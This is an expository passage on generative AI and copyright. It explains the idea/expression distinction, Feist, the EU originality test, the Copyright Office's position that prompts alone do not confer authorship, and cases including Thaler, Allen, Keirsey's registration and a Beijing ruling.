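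The bet tests whether the artist can draw, not whether they drew the disputed picture. A skilled artist who generated a commission could pass, and an honest one could freeze in front of hundreds of viewers and fail. Refusing looks like guilt, although one participant pointed out that plenty of artists are socially anxious. One accused artist found the demand to film her hands degrading. The 17 interviewees described no completed bet that ended in the artist's favor, but only three interviewees had been accused, so the study may have missed artists whom the vote cleared.

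Artists also post less dramatic evidence, such as time-lapse videos, unfinished versions and files that keep each layer of a drawing separate, but Shen and colleagues report that accusers examine it as suspiciously as the finished picture. One artist's video made matters worse because it started with clean line work and showed no rough draft. Some programs can now take a finished picture and generate a video of its supposed drawing, which is a good reason to insist on a live video.

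Some websites check for AI-generated images themselves. Mihuashi, a Chinese commission platform, reviews and certifies artists and flags suspected AI-generated pictures. The stock-image site requires labels and uses its own detection tools. According to Shaw's article for Art Basel, European law requires the makers of generative programs to put machine-readable markers in synthetic images, but galleries must label a work only if it meets the legal definition of a deepfake.

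Novelists can't easily livestream a year of typing to prove they wrote a book, and drafts are easy to generate, but publishers can examine the finished text. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention that Hachette canceled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found that most of it was AI-generated. Such an analysis can suggest that a program wrote the sentences, but it can't show how long the author spent choosing among them.

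## How copyright law separates an idea from its expression

Copyright lets authors stop other people from copying their expression of an idea, but anyone may use the idea itself. Congress wrote this rule into the Copyright Act of 1976, although American judges had applied it for much longer. Charles Selden published a book on a new method of bookkeeping, and his widow later tried to stop a competitor from selling forms for a similar method. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court ruled that the copyright covered Selden's explanation of the method, not the method itself.

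Under this rule, the stranger with a great idea for a novel has nothing left to sell once the novelist has heard it. But the rule is poor evidence that ideas have little value. Judges leave ideas unprotected largely because other authors need them, and the more useful an idea is, the more harm it would do to let one person own it.

### Stories, photographs and commissions

In 1930 the federal judge Learned Hand compared *Abie's Irish Rose*, a hit play by Anne Nichols, with a film called *The Cohens and the Kellys*. In both, a Jewish family and an Irish family quarrel after their children marry. Hand pointed out that anyone can describe a play in more and more general terms by leaving out incidents, until only its subject remains. At some point the description no longer includes the author's expression, only ideas. "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary," he wrote, "and nobody ever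 can." He decided that the film had taken only ideas.

Under Hand's method, the premise about the widow who inherits a lighthouse is an idea, but a detailed sequence of scenes could be expression, even if a copier rewrote every sentence. A novelist can work out those scenes before starting the book, so expression in the legal sense includes some of what this reference calls the idea. Copyright law gives less weight to sentences than Chiang does.

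Judges separate the protected and unprotected parts of a photograph in a similar way. In 2007 Donald Harney photographed a man leaving a Boston church with his small daughter on his back. The man turned out to be an impostor who later abducted her, and Sony restaged the picture with actors for a television film. An appeals court ruled for Sony in 2013. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a government brief in a lawsuit by Jason Allen, lists what Harney did not own, including the pose, the clothes and the church against a blue sky, all of which he had found in front of his camera. The picture was newsworthy because of the man's identity, which no photographer could own either.

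The brief also cites cases in which one person supplied the ideas and another carried them out. In 1989 a court held that a woman who had told programmers what tasks some software should perform, and how it should sort data, was not one of its authors. In 1990 another court reached the same conclusion about a home builder who had given a draftsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. But in 1991 a third court found that a man who had assembled a series of maps, and told a printing firm in detail how to combine them, could be the author of the result. The firm only had to transcribe what he had decided, as Milton's secretaries did for *Paradise Lost*. An author can therefore keep the copyright while delegating the manual work, but usually not while delegating the details.

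### The telephone book

Rural Telephone Service, a phone company in Kansas, published an alphabetical directory of its customers. Feist Publications, which compiled directories for larger areas, asked for a license to use the listings, and Rural refused. Feist copied many of them anyway, including four fake entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers. Some courts had held that the labor of collecting facts earned copyright protection, a doctrine known as "sweat of the brow."

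In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, which gave copyright protection to works for the labor put into them. To be original, a work must come from its author rather than from somebody else's work, and it must have "at least some minimal degree of creativity." Rural's phone directory listed its subscribers by surname, which took effort but hardly any choice, so the listings failed the test. The Court added that most works pass easily. Even a limerick written in a minute passes, because the test does not depend on the time or effort spent.

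*Feist* supports part of what makers say, because the Court gave more weight to a small creative choice than to a great deal of work. It doesn't support novelists such as Morris who think generated writing lacks value because no human effort went into it. It also doesn't support the view that more or better choices deserve more credit, since the Court asked only whether there was any creativity.

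### Free and creative choices

In 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that football fixture lists could not get copyright for the work and skill of drawing them up unless they were also original. However, someone who invests substantially in collecting data for a database can get a separate EU right that lasts 15 years.

To decide whether copyright protects a work, the Court of Justice of the European Union asks whether the work reflects its author's personality through free and creative choices. It applied this test to furniture on December 4, 2025. The Swedish firm Asplund had complained that the retailer Mio sold dining tables much like Asplund's, and the Swiss maker of the USM Haller shelving system had sued a German online shop, konektra. Furniture has to meet the same standard as any other work, according to the Court's press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian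 objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025). A table leg's thickness doesn't count as a free choice if the designer chose it because a thinner leg would snap. A free choice counts only if it leaves the author's imprint by giving the object a unique appearance.

In principle this asks for more than *Feist*, since a choice can be free and still too ordinary. But designers can meet the standard by arranging familiar shapes creatively, and they don't need recognition from experts or museums. Before the ruling, Bently, Derclaye and other European scholars (2025) noted in an opinion, *The Protection of Works of Applied Art under EU Copyright Law*, that the Court had already recognized the dangers of protecting useful objects too generously. Copyright lasts much longer than the separate protection for designs, so a low standard could stop competitors from copying a table's design for decades.

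Judges may consider a designer's intentions, but the Court places these "within the realm of ideas" and protects them only as far as the designer has expressed them in the object. D Young & Co, a firm of patent and trademark attorneys, adds that the designer's choices must be visible in it. Although Collingwood's tune could be complete in the composer's head, a design that stays in the designer's head has no legal effect when a judge decides whether one table copies another. The furniture cases didn't involve AI, but by the same reasoning users of an image generator would presumably need to point to their own choices in the picture.

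### Prompts as instructions

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, brought the first American court case over copyright in generated pictures. He had applied to register a picture and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025. The judges relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, which makes copyright last for the author's life plus 70 years and gives some rights to the author's widow or widower, terms that don't fit a program. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

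Courts had already refused to recognize other nonhuman authors. The Congressional Research Service mentions a monkey that took photographs of itself, celestial beings who supposedly inspired a book, and a living garden. The garden case is the closest to generative AI. An artist had planted wildflowers in a Chicago park, and the court held that works that owe their form to the forces of nature can't be copyrighted. Young and Terrone see influence without control in both gardening and prompting, and that influence wasn't enough for copyright, at least in that case.

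The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that Thaler never claimed that a human had contributed to the picture. The court in *Thaler* therefore didn't decide how much a person must contribute. That leaves the question open for most people who generate pictures, since they say that they contributed something.

The U.S. Copyright Office took up that question in its January 2025 report, after receiving more than 10,000 comments on AI and copyright. It concluded that existing law was adequate and that using AI to assist a person doesn't affect protection, but that prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. The law firm Finnegan quotes the Office's description of prompts as "instructions that convey unprotectible ideas." A user may have a picture in mind, but the program determines the particular lines and colors, as it did with the cat's breed and pose.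 The user is therefore more like the home builder with the thumbnail sketch than the man with the maps.

For his article *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt*, the economist Joshua Gans had a program draw an official opening a can of worms. He didn't know what the picture would look like, and he gathered from the Office's reasoning that he might own the wording of his prompt but not the picture. That is odd if the picture is what he wanted, but it follows from the rule, because he chose the words.

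The Office limited its conclusion about prompts to the technology generally available at the time. The conclusion depends on how much control programs give their users, so it could change with new programs even if the law stayed the same.

### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Allen applied to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* in September 2022, soon after it won its prize in Colorado. He named himself as the only author and didn't mention Midjourney. The Copyright Office had learned from news coverage that he had used it, and asked how he had made the picture. Allen replied that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four images each time, and he could ask for four variations on any image he liked. He would not show the Office his prompts, which he thought would be like explaining a magic trick, but said they covered things like subject, tone, color, composition and era.

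The Office found that his later edits in Photoshop added some authorship of his own. It offered to consider registering those edits if he gave up any claim to the Midjourney image underneath, and he declined. After two unsuccessful requests for reconsideration, he sued.

Under *Feist*, the number of prompts doesn't help Allen. In its brief, the U.S. Copyright Office compares him to a collector who gives a painter general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one, which may be hard work but doesn't make the collector the painter. Allen has compared his use of Midjourney to using a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. In the main precedent on cameras, an 1884 case, the Supreme Court accepted that Napoleon Sarony was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. The government replies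 that nothing in Allen's account of his prompts amounts to that.

Allen also argues that artists may adopt accidents as their own. He cites a 1951 opinion about engravings, in which the judges suggested that an engraver startled by a clap of thunder could keep the copyright in the slip. The government answers that the slip still comes from the engraver's own hand. This is a good answer to that argument, because an engraver whose hand jumps has changed a picture of their own making, whereas Allen was choosing among pictures that the program had made.

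The government's case is weaker where it claims that Allen could only accept or reject a whole image at each stage. Its own summary of the facts describes the variations feature, which carries over the style and composition of the image the user picks. If the final picture came from several such picks, Allen's earlier choices did affect it, though nobody can tell how much without a full record. The government also says that the case doesn't concern newer programs that let users revise an image in plain English. Even a clear defeat for Allen would therefore not settle the copyright status of pictures that people edit region by region.

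The suit was still pending in Colorado on May 28, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

### Ten minutes and 35 changes

On January 30, 2025, the Copyright Office registered a picture called *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. It shows a face made of fragments like stained glass, with flowing yellow hair. Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI company Invoke, began with a generated image, selected a part of it, had the program fill that part again, and chose among the results. Mondaq's *AI Generated Art Copyright Office Weighs In Again* reports that he did this 35 times and that he and his team compared the process to making a collage from old photographs. A collage artist can own the arrangement without owning the photographs. Invoke likewise claimed only the selection, coordination and arrangement of the fragments,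 not the fragments themselves.

Keirsey's changes took ten minutes, and Patry (2025), in *Cheese and AI*, sees little difference between the first image and the last. Allen spent roughly 80 hours with Midjourney and got no registration. The comparison is a little unfair to the Office, because Keirsey asked for narrow rights, while Allen refused them when offered. Still, it shows how low the threshold is. The Office accepted a few dozen choices about where to change a picture without asking whether they were good.

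The Office had rejected Keirsey's application in August 2024. PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025) reports that it reversed its decision after he sent a video of himself making the picture. This is in tension with an American precedent, which the government quotes against Allen, that judges should look "only at the final product, not the process." The two positions are compatible if they answer different questions. Judges can assess whether a picture is creative by looking at it, but they can't tell from the picture alone who made which part. Two identical pictures could therefore have different owners, or one could have no owner, depending on how each was made.

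Writers can get the same kind of narrow registration. In April 2024 the Office registered Elisa Shupe's novel *AI Machinations*, which she had made with ChatGPT. According to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*, the registration covers her selection, coordination and arrangement of the generated text but not the text itself. If Chiang is right that much of a novel's value comes from its sentences, the registration covers the less important part of Shupe's novel.

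### The Beijing ruling

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court reached a different conclusion about prompts. A man named Li had used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. A blogger used it without his permission to illustrate a poem. Li had typed many terms for what he wanted and many more for what he wanted to avoid, set the program's parameters, looked at the result and adjusted it. The court held that these choices reflected his own aesthetic judgment, treated the program as his tool and recognized him as the author. It ordered the blogger to apologize and pay him 500 yuan, about $70.

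Li worked much as Allen did, probably with far fewer attempts. He showed the court his prompts and settings, but the Copyright Office's reasoning would probably still have counted against him. The Office asks whether the user determined the details of the picture. The Beijing judges found that the picture reflected Li's choices, even though the program had drawn every line. Both the Office and the court accept that anyone may use an idea and that an author must make choices. They disagree about whether choosing what to ask for counts as a choice about expression.

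The ruling came from a court of first instance and doesn't bind other Chinese judges. A court in Zhangjiagang later denied copyright in Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair to a designer who couldn't produce records of how the pictures came about.

### Ownership and merit

Allen told the Colorado court that his picture could not be called "garden variety" because it had won a state art competition. The government answered that the Copyright Office had never called it that. Under the Office's handbook, examiners are not to consider a work's "aesthetic value, artistic merit, or intrinsic quality." American judges have been wary of judging artistic merit since at least 1903, when Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the copyright in some circus posters and warned that people trained only in law would be dangerous judges of pictures.

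Legal authorship can also belong to someone who didn't make the work. Keirsey made the choices in *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, but its legal author is Invoke. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (2025) explains that this is because American law treats an employer as the author of what its employees make in their jobs.

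The law can also leave the most valuable part of a work unprotected. In 2019 Maurizio Cattelan taped a banana to a wall and called it *Comedian*. Joe Morford, an artist who had taped up a banana years earlier, sued him. A Florida judge ruled for Cattelan in 2023, partly because nobody can own the idea of taping a banana to a wall. The next year a buyer at Sotheby's paid $6.2 million for one of the three versions of *Comedian*, which came with a certificate and instructions for replacing the banana.
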